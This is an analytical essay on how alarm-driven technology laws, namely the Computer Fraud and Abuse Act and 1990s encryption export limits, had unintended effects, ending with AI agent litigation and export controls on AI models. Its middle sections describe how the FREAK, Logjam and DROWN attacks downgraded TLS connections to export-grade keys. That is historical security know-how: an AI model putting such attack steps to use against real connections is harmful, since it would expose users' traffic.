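# Unintended long-run effects of early internet laws passed in alarm, and lessons for AI statutes

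## What counts as an unintended consequence of a technology law

An unintended consequence of a technology law is a lasting effect that is not among the law's stated purposes. Since the 1980s, legislatures, most often the United States Congress, have passed laws in response to public alarm about teenage hackers, online pornography, pirated films, children's data and sex trafficking, and in recent years about deepfakes and chatbots. Many of these laws achieved part of what their sponsors promised, but some of their largest effects were on companies, users and engineers whom the sponsors had hardly mentioned.

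Under this definition, an effect that was not among the law's aims is unintended even if someone predicted it. In everyday speech "unintended" often means "unforeseen", but the definition deliberately leaves foresight out because opponents of internet bills have sometimes described the side effects in detail before the vote.

### How alarm grows

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term "moral panic" its standard meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to seaside fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In a moral panic, he wrote, a condition, an episode or a group of people "emerges to become defined as a threat to societal values and interests". Newspapers and broadcasters present it in stereotyped form, editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and accredited experts announce diagnoses and remedies. The condition then fades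 or gets worse. Cohen called the people at the center of such episodes folk devils. An Open University teaching text on his work describes them as invented figures onto whom others project a range of anxieties. Cohen thought that some panics lead to changes in the law, though others have no lasting effect.

His theory also predicted that condemnation would make the misbehavior worse, as Mods and Rockers came to see themselves as the warring camps described in the newspapers. *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008), a review of the field, notes that this was hard to demonstrate. The pattern in the public reaction, which is what leads to statutes, was much clearer.

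A moral panic is a surge of public alarm, larger than the evidence available at the time supports, about a perceived threat to shared values. Calling something a panic implies that the alarm is disproportionate, and people use the word for campaigns they dislike, so a usable definition has to rest on something checkable. The standard is the evidence available at the time because legislators in 1995 could not consult studies from 2005. The definition does not settle whether the resulting law was good, since Congress can pass a good law in a panic or a bad one after calm deliberation with experts.

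In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein later supplied a mechanism for the sequence Cohen described. It begins with the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut by which people judge how likely an event is from how easily an example comes to mind. Two social processes then act on this heuristic. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt what others appear to believe, which gives the next person one more apparent believer to copy. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the danger keep quiet or join in because they would lose approval by voicing doubt. Their silence makes the belief look unanimous, examples of the danger fill the news, and the examples come to mind even more easily. Kuran and Sunstein call the combination an availability cascade, and they call someone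 who sets out to start one, for selfish or unselfish reasons, an availability entrepreneur.

Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, which the Hooker Chemical Company filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste and then sold to the local school board for $1. The canal overflowed in 1976. Two years later, after frightening stories in the local paper, a resident named Lois Gibbs organized her neighbors, and the governor agreed to move 239 families at state expense. In 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more, days after the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a study of residents' chromosomes that reviewers later discredited. An expert panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its view made no appreciable difference. Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, with $1.6 billion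 for cleaning up waste sites, and by 1994 had allocated $13.6 billion. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published an analysis of some 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater and reported no evidence of contamination.

That finding changed little. Kuran and Sunstein argue that once a policy is in place, anyone who voices doubt damages their own reputation and has almost no chance of changing the public's mind alone. Most doubters therefore stay silent, and younger people learn the accepted view. This is how Kuran and Sunstein explain laws that outlast the evidence behind them.

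The theory should be applied with care, though. Kuran and Sunstein themselves say that cascades often do good by forcing attention onto neglected problems, and the EPA was already drafting a waste-site law before their example, Love Canal, reached the national news. A confident judgment that a danger was imaginary can also become outdated. A 2011 follow-up study of former Love Canal residents by Austin and colleagues found somewhat more premature births than expected among children born there before the evacuation.

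### Merton's five causes

Alarm helps explain why a legislature acts quickly. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), a short article by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, is the usual starting point for explaining why the results then differ from the plan. Merton listed five causes.

The first of Merton's five causes of unintended consequences is ignorance. People who must act now cannot find out everything relevant in time, and some of it nobody could know. Congress, for example, voted on computer crime in 1986, before the web existed. The second cause is error, which Merton thought often came from the habit of assuming that what worked last time will work again. A legislator who pictures a website as a bookshop or a television station risks this mistake. The third cause, and the closest of the five to panic, is what he called the "imperious immediacy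 of interest", in which someone wants the first result so badly that they never consider the later ones.

Basic values can have the same effect, because a person who acts on principle may regard the consequences as irrelevant. Legislators voting to protect children may do this. Merton's last cause is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that changes behavior and so makes itself false. Such predictions make it harder to judge how accurate critics were. If opponents warn that a bill will wreck small websites and the drafters narrow the bill in response, the warning will look wrong afterwards.

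Merton also pointed to two difficulties in studying unintended consequences. It is hard to tell which effects an action caused, and it is hard to establish what the actor originally wanted, since people revise their purposes after the fact. His example was a rider who is thrown from a horse and says he was simply dismounting. Merton also warned readers not to assume that unforeseen effects are necessarily bad.

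### Comparing purposes with effects

A workable test has to deal with both difficulties. It begins with the written record of a law's purposes: the text, any formal findings, the committee reports and what the sponsors told their colleagues before the vote. This record substitutes for a single intention, which never existed because several hundred people vote on a bill for different reasons. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made this point in the title of a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*.

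The next step is to identify the law's effects and estimate how well they have been measured. The best evidence is usually a natural experiment, a study that compares people or firms affected by a legal change with similar ones that were not. Internet statutes often take effect across a whole country on one day, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers must then rely on court files, company statements and traffic figures, which can more easily show that something happened after a law than that the law caused it. They must also compare what happened with what would have happened without the law, including any harm that would have continued.

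Effects outside the stated purposes then fall into three groups.

- **Effects nobody foresaw.** These make a case for review dates and sunset clauses (provisions that end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it), since better hearings could not have caught them.
- **Effects critics predicted.** Here the legislature had the warning and either disbelieved it or accepted the cost. A fair count includes the predictions that failed, which people forget sooner than the ones that came true.
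- **Effects some backers wanted.** The economist Bruce Yandle described the type in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983): Baptists supported the Sunday closing of liquor stores on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained from a day without competition. Such an effect is unintended only as far as the public record goes.

The third group requires the most proof. A company's profit from a law does not show that the company sought it or that any legislator meant to provide it. Lobbying records, early drafts and the beneficiaries' own statements can show that the benefit was intended.

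Not all of these laws came from panic. American limits on exporting encryption began as security policy, backed by intelligence agencies rather than a frightened public. The 1998 law against breaking digital locks owed much to lobbying by the film, music and software industries. Both belong in this history because their side effects reached companies and users in the same ways as the side effects of laws that did come from panic.

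### Five routes from statute to market

Over-compliance means removing or refusing more than a law requires, because mistakes are expensive. Suppose a service earns *v* from keeping a lawful post, pays *L* for keeping an unlawful one, and believes the post is unlawful with probability *p*. Keeping the post earns (1 − *p*)*v* and costs *pL* on average, so a service that cares only about money removes it whenever *p* is greater than *v* / (*v* + *L*). If *v* is one cent and *L* is $1,000, it removes any post that it thinks has more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unlawful. Real firms do not calculate post by post, and they do care about their users' goodwill. But this calculation omits most of the loss from removing a lawful post, because that loss falls on the person who wrote it.

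Besides over-compliance, a law can cause displacement, in which users or sellers move to services that the law does not reach or that ignore it. Displacement is easy to mistake for success because visits to the site that obeys the law fall. Researchers can tell how many people stopped and how many moved only if they also count visits to rival sites.

Repurposing is the use of a statute against conduct unrelated to the concern that produced it. It requires broad wording and someone with a reason to exploit that wording. Laws that let private parties sue are more likely to be repurposed than laws that only prosecutors can enforce, because a company with a commercial grievance will argue for interpretations that a prosecutor might not pursue.

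Some effects persist in software after a law is repealed. Engineers write legal limits into products and shared technical standards, and other engineers build on those standards. Old devices still depend on the resulting code, and no manufacturer wants to be the first to cut them off. In the 1990s, for example, companies deliberately weakened encryption to meet American export limits, and this export-grade encryption stayed in web software long after the limits ended.

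Finally, a law can have unintended consequences when a court strikes down one part and leaves the rest in force, which lawyers call severance. If the law paired a duty with a protection as a bargain, one can survive without the other. Section 230, under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of material supplied by others, survived after courts struck down the indecency rules that Congress enacted alongside it in 1996.

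### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 1986 to 2026

In the summer of 1983, the film *WarGames* showed a teenager dialing into a military computer from his bedroom and nearly starting a nuclear war. Within weeks, newspapers were reporting on a real group of hackers, the 414s. These teenagers and young men from Milwaukee had entered computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and a New York cancer hospital, largely by using default or easily guessed passwords. One of them testified before a House subcommittee, whose members also watched a clip from the film. In 1984, a House committee report cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of what a home computer with automatic dialing could do.

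The episode was only partly a moral panic. No teenager was close to launching a missile, and the 414s did little damage. But the computers were badly protected, and break-ins became a serious problem.

Congress passed a narrow computer-crime law in 1984 and broadened it two years later as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its stated purpose was to punish people who broke into certain computers, chiefly those of the federal government and financial institutions, to steal information, commit fraud or do damage. In 1994 Congress let victims sue for damages, and in 1996 it extended the main information-theft offense to any "protected computer", which now covers practically every machine on the internet. The law still made it an offense to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", a phrase Congress never defined.

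The Act did serve its stated purpose. In 1990 a jury convicted Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had disabled thousands of machines in 1988, and prosecutors have used the Act against intruders ever since. It is much harder to know how many break-ins the Act deterred, because it applies nationwide and leaves no unaffected region for comparison.

After the amendments, companies began to use the law to sue competitors over web scraping, the automatic copying of information from web pages. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a student-travel company from using a scraper to collect a rival's prices. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, a firm that had gathered users' data with their consent but continued after Facebook told it in writing to stop. Prosecutors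 also tried new uses of the law. In 2008 they won a conviction against Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, over a false MySpace profile that broke the site's terms of service, but the trial judge threw out the conviction the next year.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use for his work. The government argued that he had exceeded his authorized access because his purpose was improper. The justices disagreed by six votes to three. They held that people exceed authorized access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, and that their motive for using the parts open to them is irrelevant. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the government's reading would criminalize employees who read the news on a work computer.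 The majority called its approach "gates-up-or-down" but did not decide whether a contract can count as a gate or only a technical barrier can.

The Ninth Circuit built on that reasoning in 2022, when it found that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not violate the Act. LinkedIn lost that appeal but later won in the trial court based on its user agreement.

The same question now arises with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into Amazon's store and told it to stop (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued days later, and its complaint called the conduct a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Perplexity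 answered that Congress had meant to prevent "breaking and entering" (Bloomberg Law, *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case*, 2026). In *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), the law professor Orin Kerr asks whether the AI company has committed a federal hacking crime if the account holder wants the agent there and Amazon does not.

In March 2026, a district judge who thought Amazon was likely to win barred Comet from Amazon's store, but the Ninth Circuit soon paused the order. Civil liberties groups sided with Perplexity in the case, and the Knight Institute warned in *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that Amazon's reading of the law would deter journalists and researchers who collect data with automated tools. At the June hearing, one appeals judge expressed concern about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban under a decades-old statute, according to Law360's running case record,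 *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

On August 4, 2026, the panel lifted the order. It reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" gains access and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers (McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges added that Amazon's theory might expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution, and that courts should read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favor. They limited the ruling to the facts before them, left tort claims open, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor on whose blog McCarthy wrote, thinks a company may still count as the one who "accesses" if it helps its agent enough, and that the opinion doesn't define how much is enough.

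On September 10, the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In the latest reported step, Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the complaint as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. In the same few days, Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, with a notice that cited Amazon's conditions of use.

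These effects fall into different groups when judged against the purposes of 1986. Nobody in that Congress foresaw shopping agents. In his 2003 article *Cybercrime's Scope*, Kerr was among those who warned about using the Act to enforce website terms. Congress had already passed the amendments that made such suits possible, so the warning could guide judges but not the original votes. Some of the Act's defenders did want a broad reading, since the Justice Department argued for one up to the Supreme Court. It is much less clear whether the sponsors of the 1994 amendment wanted companies to sue their competitors.

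The scare over *WarGames* is also at most a distant cause of Amazon's suit, because the 1986 text could not have supported the suit without the two amendments and two decades of broad readings by judges. Amazon's turn to contract law suggests that much of the dispute would exist even without the Act, which added the threat of federal prosecution.

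## 1992 to 2026: Export limits on encryption and the weak ciphers they left behind

American limits on exporting encryption shaped the software that protects web traffic. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the United States regulated its export under the same law as weapons exports. The State Department's Munitions List covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", and a company needed a license to export it.

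The most detailed account of this system is *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and technology. After talking to senior officials, the Council's committee identified two purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world, so that the National Security Agency (NSA) could keep reading foreign communications. The second was to watch and influence what companies built, and firms had to show the government their products before exporting them.

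Products classed as munitions needed an export license from the State Department, which could refuse one on general grounds of national interest. The department had no deadline, and no judge could review its decision. The Commerce Department kept a separate list for goods with both civilian and military uses. It had to decide within 120 days, could refuse only on specific grounds and had to consider whether foreign firms already sold something equivalent. Software companies spent much of the 1990s trying to move their products from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's.

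Intelligence officials worried mainly about losing access to foreign messages but seldom said so in public. Police agencies later warned of dangers that voters could picture more easily. In 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh told the Senate Judiciary Committee that unbreakable encryption would let drug lords, terrorists and violent gangs discuss their crimes with impunity.

### The 40-bit compromise

By the early 1990s, software companies wanted to build encryption into ordinary products, and more than half of their sales came from abroad. According to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), America's allies had dropped their export bans after the Soviet collapse, but the NSA still refused most requests. Mel Levine, a California congressman, then introduced a bill to allow the export of any commercially available encryption program. On July 17, 1992, while the bill was pending, the Bush administration and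 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on much narrower terms.

Under the agreement, companies could easily export mass-market software if it used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers made by RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. The public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key were also limited to 512 bits. The National Research Council committee looked for the analysis behind the 40-bit figure, found none, and concluded that it was probably a political compromise. The State Department published the technical conditions in its own newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

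Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a million keys a second takes 12.7 days to try them all, and one that tests a billion a second takes 18 minutes. On average, the search finds the right key halfway through. The government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the agreement kept out of exported mass-market software, had 56-bit keys. Trying all of those takes 65,536 times as long, or about 2.3 years at a billion keys a second. Trying all 128-bit keys would take the same computer about 10^22 years.

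Public keys at the 512-bit limit were weaker than their length suggests, because an attacker does not have to try every possible value. To break RSA, the common type, an attacker needs to find the two prime numbers whose product is part of the key, and mathematicians have methods for this that are much faster than guessing. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999, using hundreds of computers over several months.

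Critics saw the problem immediately. Garfinkel's news report on the agreement, *NSA allows encryption*, quoted Dave Banisar of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, who said 40-bit encryption would "promulgate a false sense of security". Avadis Tevanian, who ran system software at the computer maker NeXT, estimated that a few hundred of his company's workstations could break a message in a day.

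### Weak encryption at home

Netscape, the leading browser company of the mid-1990s, designed a protocol called SSL (Secure Sockets Layer) to protect passwords and card numbers on their way to a website. It then produced two editions of its browser: a boxed edition with 128-bit encryption, sold in the United States and Canada, and an edition on its website, which it limited to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Downloading was so much easier than buying a box that the weak edition became the more common one even in the United States, where no law restricted the strength of the encryption people used.

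The National Research Council committee documented similar choices by other companies. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not. Writing a second version cost fairly little, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions cost much more. Companies also could not predict which products the government would approve.

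This uncertainty led people to remove more cryptography than the rules required. Products that only checked a user's identity were exempt from the munitions rules, yet most sites that distributed Kerberos, a widely used login system, removed all of its cryptographic code, including the part that checked identity. One company told the committee that it had removed every cryptographic feature from a product because it expected trouble with the license. Small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to give up on encryption altogether.

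The committee concluded that the controls had weakened many products on sale in the United States. The FBI agreed in written testimony that the controls might well have slowed domestic sales. These effects were unintended, since the controls were formally aimed at foreigners, but the FBI may have welcomed them because it wanted to keep its ability to read criminals' messages.

The exported edition soon proved weak. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA took up a public challenge to decrypt a record of a fictitious order to Netscape's online shop. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, he tried slightly more than half of the possible keys, at roughly 800,000 keys a second, and found the right one in eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also needed eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics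 computer.

### Bernstein and the retreat from the controls

The controls also covered knowledge, so a researcher who explained an encryption method to a foreign colleague could technically be exporting arms. The State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had source code printed in it, but refused permission for a floppy disk with the same code. Prosecutors also investigated Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, after someone else posted the program on the internet. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

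Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm and a program that implemented it. In February 1995 he sued the government, arguing that the license requirement was a prior restraint, an official veto on speech before anyone hears it. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss the case and held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. Later that year she ruled that the licensing scheme for encryption software was unconstitutional. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and *Bernstein v. United States* ended in 2003 without a binding appeals ruling.

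The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government retreated in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control over exports of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export 56-bit products, but only if they committed to building "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. In 1998 the administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products, which then needed only a single technical review, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*. The administration also allowed exports of stronger encryption to favored customers, such as insurance companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that private individuals who wanted to encrypt their email still faced restrictions.

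In September 1999 the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. It is hard to tell how much Bernstein contributed to this change, because industry lobbying, rival bills in Congress and the public breaking of 40-bit keys were also pushing the government to loosen the limits.

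### Lost sales and foreign substitutes

American companies had said throughout that the controls were giving the market to foreign competitors, but their estimates of the damage varied widely. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that put known losses in 1993 at $160 million. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, said that same year that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. A group of computer makers forecast that $3 billion to $6 billion in encryption sales would be at risk in 2000, along with $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of related computer systems.

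The National Research Council committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it accepted a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year. Lost sales were hard to count because foreign customers who rejected an American product seldom said whether the reason was its weak encryption, its price, or both. They were also hard to value. People bought a program like Lotus Notes to work together, not for its encryption, so if a customer turned it down because the encryption was too weak, it was unclear whether the loss was the value of the encryption or of the whole product. Companies also withheld some evidence because they feared that public complaints would hurt their next license application.

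By March 30, 1996, Trusted Information Systems, an American security firm, had counted 1,181 cryptography products worldwide, and critics of the export controls often cited its survey. The count was weak evidence of quality, since at one stage the firm had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products and knew the rest from brochures. When the committee read a sample of the foreign brochures and manuals, it found a British product that accepted one-character keys and an Israeli one with a "super-password" set by the vendor. It did not think comparable American products were any better. Most foreign products were also separate security tools, and a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. In the mid-1990s, losing sales to foreign sellers was more a risk than an established fact.

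In the late 1990s, South Korean banks wanted to move online, but the American browsers available to their customers offered only 40-bit encryption. The government's Korea Information Security Agency therefore developed a 128-bit cipher called SEED. Since browsers did not include SEED, banks supplied it as an add-on that each customer had to install. Most banks chose ActiveX, Microsoft's technology for running programs inside a web page, which worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows. South Korean regulators also required government-accredited digital certificates for online banking and larger card payments, and the software for these certificates used the same kind of add-on.

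The United States had lifted its limit by 2000, but South Korea kept its system. For years, people who used a Mac or a browser other than Internet Explorer could not use most Korean banking sites. Keechang Kim, a law professor at Korea University, sued a certificate issuer for supporting only Internet Explorer, and lost. Pressure for change grew in 2014, when President Park Geun-hye complained that Chinese fans of a Korean television drama could not buy the heroine's coat from Korean shops online. Regulators began to remove the requirements, and in 2020 the National Assembly abolished the special legal status of the accredited certificates.

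The limit on American exports led South Korea to want its own cipher and helped tie the country's banks to Internet Explorer, which nobody in Washington seems to have predicted. The banks' long dependence on the browser had more to do with the Korean certificate rules, and with Microsoft's hold on the market when the banks built their systems, than with the export limit.

### How a connection chooses its cipher

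The 40-bit and 512-bit options also survived in web software, where researchers found ways to exploit them in 2015 and 2016. Browsers and web servers set up encrypted connections using a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security), which succeeded SSL in 1999. In simplified form, the setup has four steps.

1. The browser sends a list of the cipher suites it supports. A cipher suite is a named combination of encryption methods.
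2. The server chooses one suite and sends its certificate, which contains its long-term public key.
3. The two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret, from which each calculates the keys for the session.
4. Each computer sends a check value calculated from the whole exchange and protected by the new secret. If someone altered an earlier message, the values will not match.

The two computers have to send the list and the choice unencrypted because they do not yet share a key. An attacker between them, such as someone on a shared wireless network, can rewrite the list to request an export suite. Step 4 should expose the change. But if the export suite is weak enough for the attacker to work out the secret in time, the attacker can also forge the check values.

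Researchers announced the FREAK attack on March 3, 2015. It used the export version of RSA, in which the server sends a temporary 512-bit key signed with its long-term key. The attacker changes the browser's request from ordinary RSA to export RSA, and the server answers with its short key. A browser should reject a short key it did not request, but because of programming mistakes, Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome accepted it. In the talk *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian, a researcher who worked on the later attacks, put the price of factoring such a key at about $100. Many servers kept the same temporary key for long periods, so an attacker who factored one key could use it against many connections.

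Logjam, made public that May, did the same to Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method in which two computers derive a shared secret from a large prime number. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015), which presented the attack, traced it to the TLS protocol itself. The server signs the prime number but not the name of the cipher suite it has chosen, so a browser cannot tell a 512-bit export exchange from an ordinary one. Breaking the exchange takes about a week of preliminary computing for each prime and then less than a minute for each connection. Most servers that offered the export option shared a single prime, the default in the Apache web server, which made the attack practical because the preliminary computing could be reused.

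The DROWN attack of March 2016 used servers that still accepted SSL 2.0, a protocol from 1995, to decrypt connections made with modern TLS (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016). It worked even when the victim's own connection had no export option. In SSL 2.0's export mode, the browser sends most of the session key unencrypted and keeps only 40 bits secret. An SSL 2.0 server also replies with an encrypted message before the client has proved that it knows the key.

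The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections to a server, then sends altered copies of their encrypted secrets to an SSL 2.0 server that uses the same RSA key. For each useful reply, the attacker tries all 2^40 session keys to find the one that fits, which reveals a little about the original secret. Decrypting one of the recorded connections took about 40,000 of these probes and 2^50 steps of computation, roughly a thousand times the work of trying every 40-bit key. The researchers did it in under eight hours on rented Amazon computers for $440.

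Research teams scanned the whole public internet to count the servers each attack could affect. The FREAK figures below come from Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015), the Logjam figures from Adrian and colleagues, and the DROWN figures from Aviram and colleagues. HTTPS is web traffic protected by SSL or TLS.

| Attack | All HTTPS servers | HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust | Top million sites |
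|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam, May 2015 | – | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN, March 2016 | 33% | 22% | 25% |

The speed of repairs varied widely. Within about a week of the FREAK announcement, the share of servers with trusted certificates that accepted export RSA had fallen from 36.7 to 6.5 percent. Among the top million sites, it fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent, so the steep drop probably reflects a few large hosting companies changing a setting. Adrian found that 1.8 percent of servers with trusted certificates still accepted export RSA by March 2016. For DROWN, 28 percent of all HTTPS servers were still vulnerable nearly four weeks after the announcement, but by 2019 the share had fallen to 1.2 percent, according to one estimate.

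These percentages measure exposure, not damage. The scans counted servers rather than visits, and FREAK also required a faulty browser. The DROWN researchers had no reason to believe anyone had used their attack before they announced it. Intelligence agencies or criminals might have used one of the three attacks without leaving evidence, but nobody has shown a loss of money or data large enough to weigh against the benefits of the export controls.

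### How much of the damage was due to the law

All three attacks depended on features that existed only because of the export limits, such as a 512-bit option in a protocol that also supported much longer keys, and an SSL 2.0 message that sends most of the key in the clear. Adrian argued that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its rules earlier, since Netscape drafted SSL 3.0 while Bernstein's suit was in progress. Aviram and colleagues likewise blamed the continuing harm on a "legacy of deliberately weakened export-grade cryptography".

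However, the law alone did not cause the attacks. The same export rules applied to every American browser maker, but Firefox's own code was not vulnerable to FREAK because its programmers had handled the unexpected key correctly. (About 7 percent of the vulnerable browsers that visited the researchers' test page identified themselves as Firefox, probably because antivirus programs were intercepting their connections.) Logjam also required a flaw in the protocol, which the protocol's designers could have avoided by having the server sign its choice of cipher suite.

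They had some warning of this kind of attack. In *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol*, Wagner and Schneier (1997) pointed out that an attacker could silently force an American user of SSL 2.0 onto export-weakened encryption, even if both computers preferred something stronger. SSL 3.0 addressed this with the check values in step 4. This protection worked only as long as an attacker could not break the weak encryption during the setup, which became easier as computers got faster each year.

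Slow maintenance explains most of the delay. Netscape replaced SSL 2.0 after about a year, and in 1996 Wagner and Schneier expected their attacks on it to become irrelevant once servers stopped accepting it. In 2016, 17 percent of HTTPS servers still accepted it. The share vulnerable to DROWN was almost twice as high, because many administrators used one RSA key for several servers, such as a website and a mail server. Some had tried to disable the export ciphers, but a bug in OpenSSL, the most widely used encryption library, let attackers select them anyway. Administrators generally supported every old cipher to avoid losing visitors, which was the standard advice at the time.

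Old cryptography causes security problems even where export law played no part. The Logjam researchers also examined 1024-bit primes, which were unrelated to the 512-bit limit. They estimated that a government able to break the most common one could eavesdrop on 18 percent of the top million HTTPS sites. Web servers would therefore have had serious weaknesses in 2015 even if Congress and the State Department had never regulated encryption.

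The export limits can therefore fairly be blamed for the weak options and much of the complexity around them, but only partly for the survival of those options after 2000. The new rules permitted strong encryption without requiring anyone to remove the weak kind, and no agency was responsible for checking. For the next fifteen years, standards committees, programmers and server administrators could have removed the export suites with little effort. Most saw no reason to, because ordinary visitors' browsers never selected them.

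### The intelligence value

The export controls achieved some of what the government wanted. In 1996, the National Research Council committee reported that much of the traffic American agencies intercepted abroad was unencrypted, and it gave the controls some of the credit. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, few foreign companies sold mainstream products with good encryption built in, and the controls had clearly kept American products with strong encryption off foreign markets. The license process also gave the NSA detailed knowledge of how the exported products worked, sometimes including their source code.

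Seen this way, some decisions that looked absurd had a certain logic. A determined foreign government could obtain PGP or type in the code from Schneier's book. The NSA had more to fear from encryption that was on by default in a popular program, because it would protect millions of people who had never thought about security. The committee said that two good copies abroad were no plausible threat, but that 20 million might be. Export-grade encryption was valuable for intelligence mainly because its default settings were weak, which also made it bad for ordinary users.

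The controls achieved part of their stated purpose, at least until the late 1990s, but this benefit was limited. Major powers already used ciphers of their own that American agencies could not break in practice. Encryption was also rare inside the United States, where strong products were legal, so a lack of interest must partly explain its rarity abroad. Senior intelligence officials told the committee that their access would shrink in the long run and that the controls could only delay this. The public record does not show what they learned during the delay, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was worth the drawbacks.

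### Export controls on AI models

Export law has since become one of the main American tools for regulating AI. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models, defined by a threshold of computing power. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it. It promised a replacement, but *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, noted that the replacement's form and timing were unclear.

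On June 12, 2026, the department went much further and ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models, which cut off American customers too, and restored them on July 1. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, said in his newsletter *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that he had to write it without Fable 5.

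Netscape had faced a similar problem thirty years earlier. It could not tell which people downloading its browser were foreigners, so it gave everyone the version with weak encryption. Online services still rarely know their users' nationality, so a rule meant only for foreigners can easily end up applying to everyone.

The legal basis for the order is uncertain. Under a doctrine called deemed export, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But users of Fable 5 never receive the model. They send it questions and get answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* described what crosses the border as access to a capability. A Harvard Law Review blog essay considered whether the Commerce Department could have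 targeted the answers, which do reach foreign users, but noted that the order named the models and did not identify any controlled output. The essay also raised the possibility of adding the models to the department's control list, which covers other technologies.

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, set out the case for the government. Export controls have long covered software and technical knowledge, and they exist to govern technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a frontier model. If officials believed that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, it was prudent to stop access first and argue about the technical details afterwards. By contrast, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the suspension arbitrary because the government had no agreed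 threshold for danger and no formal testing process, and argued that officials had used export law for a purpose it was not designed for.

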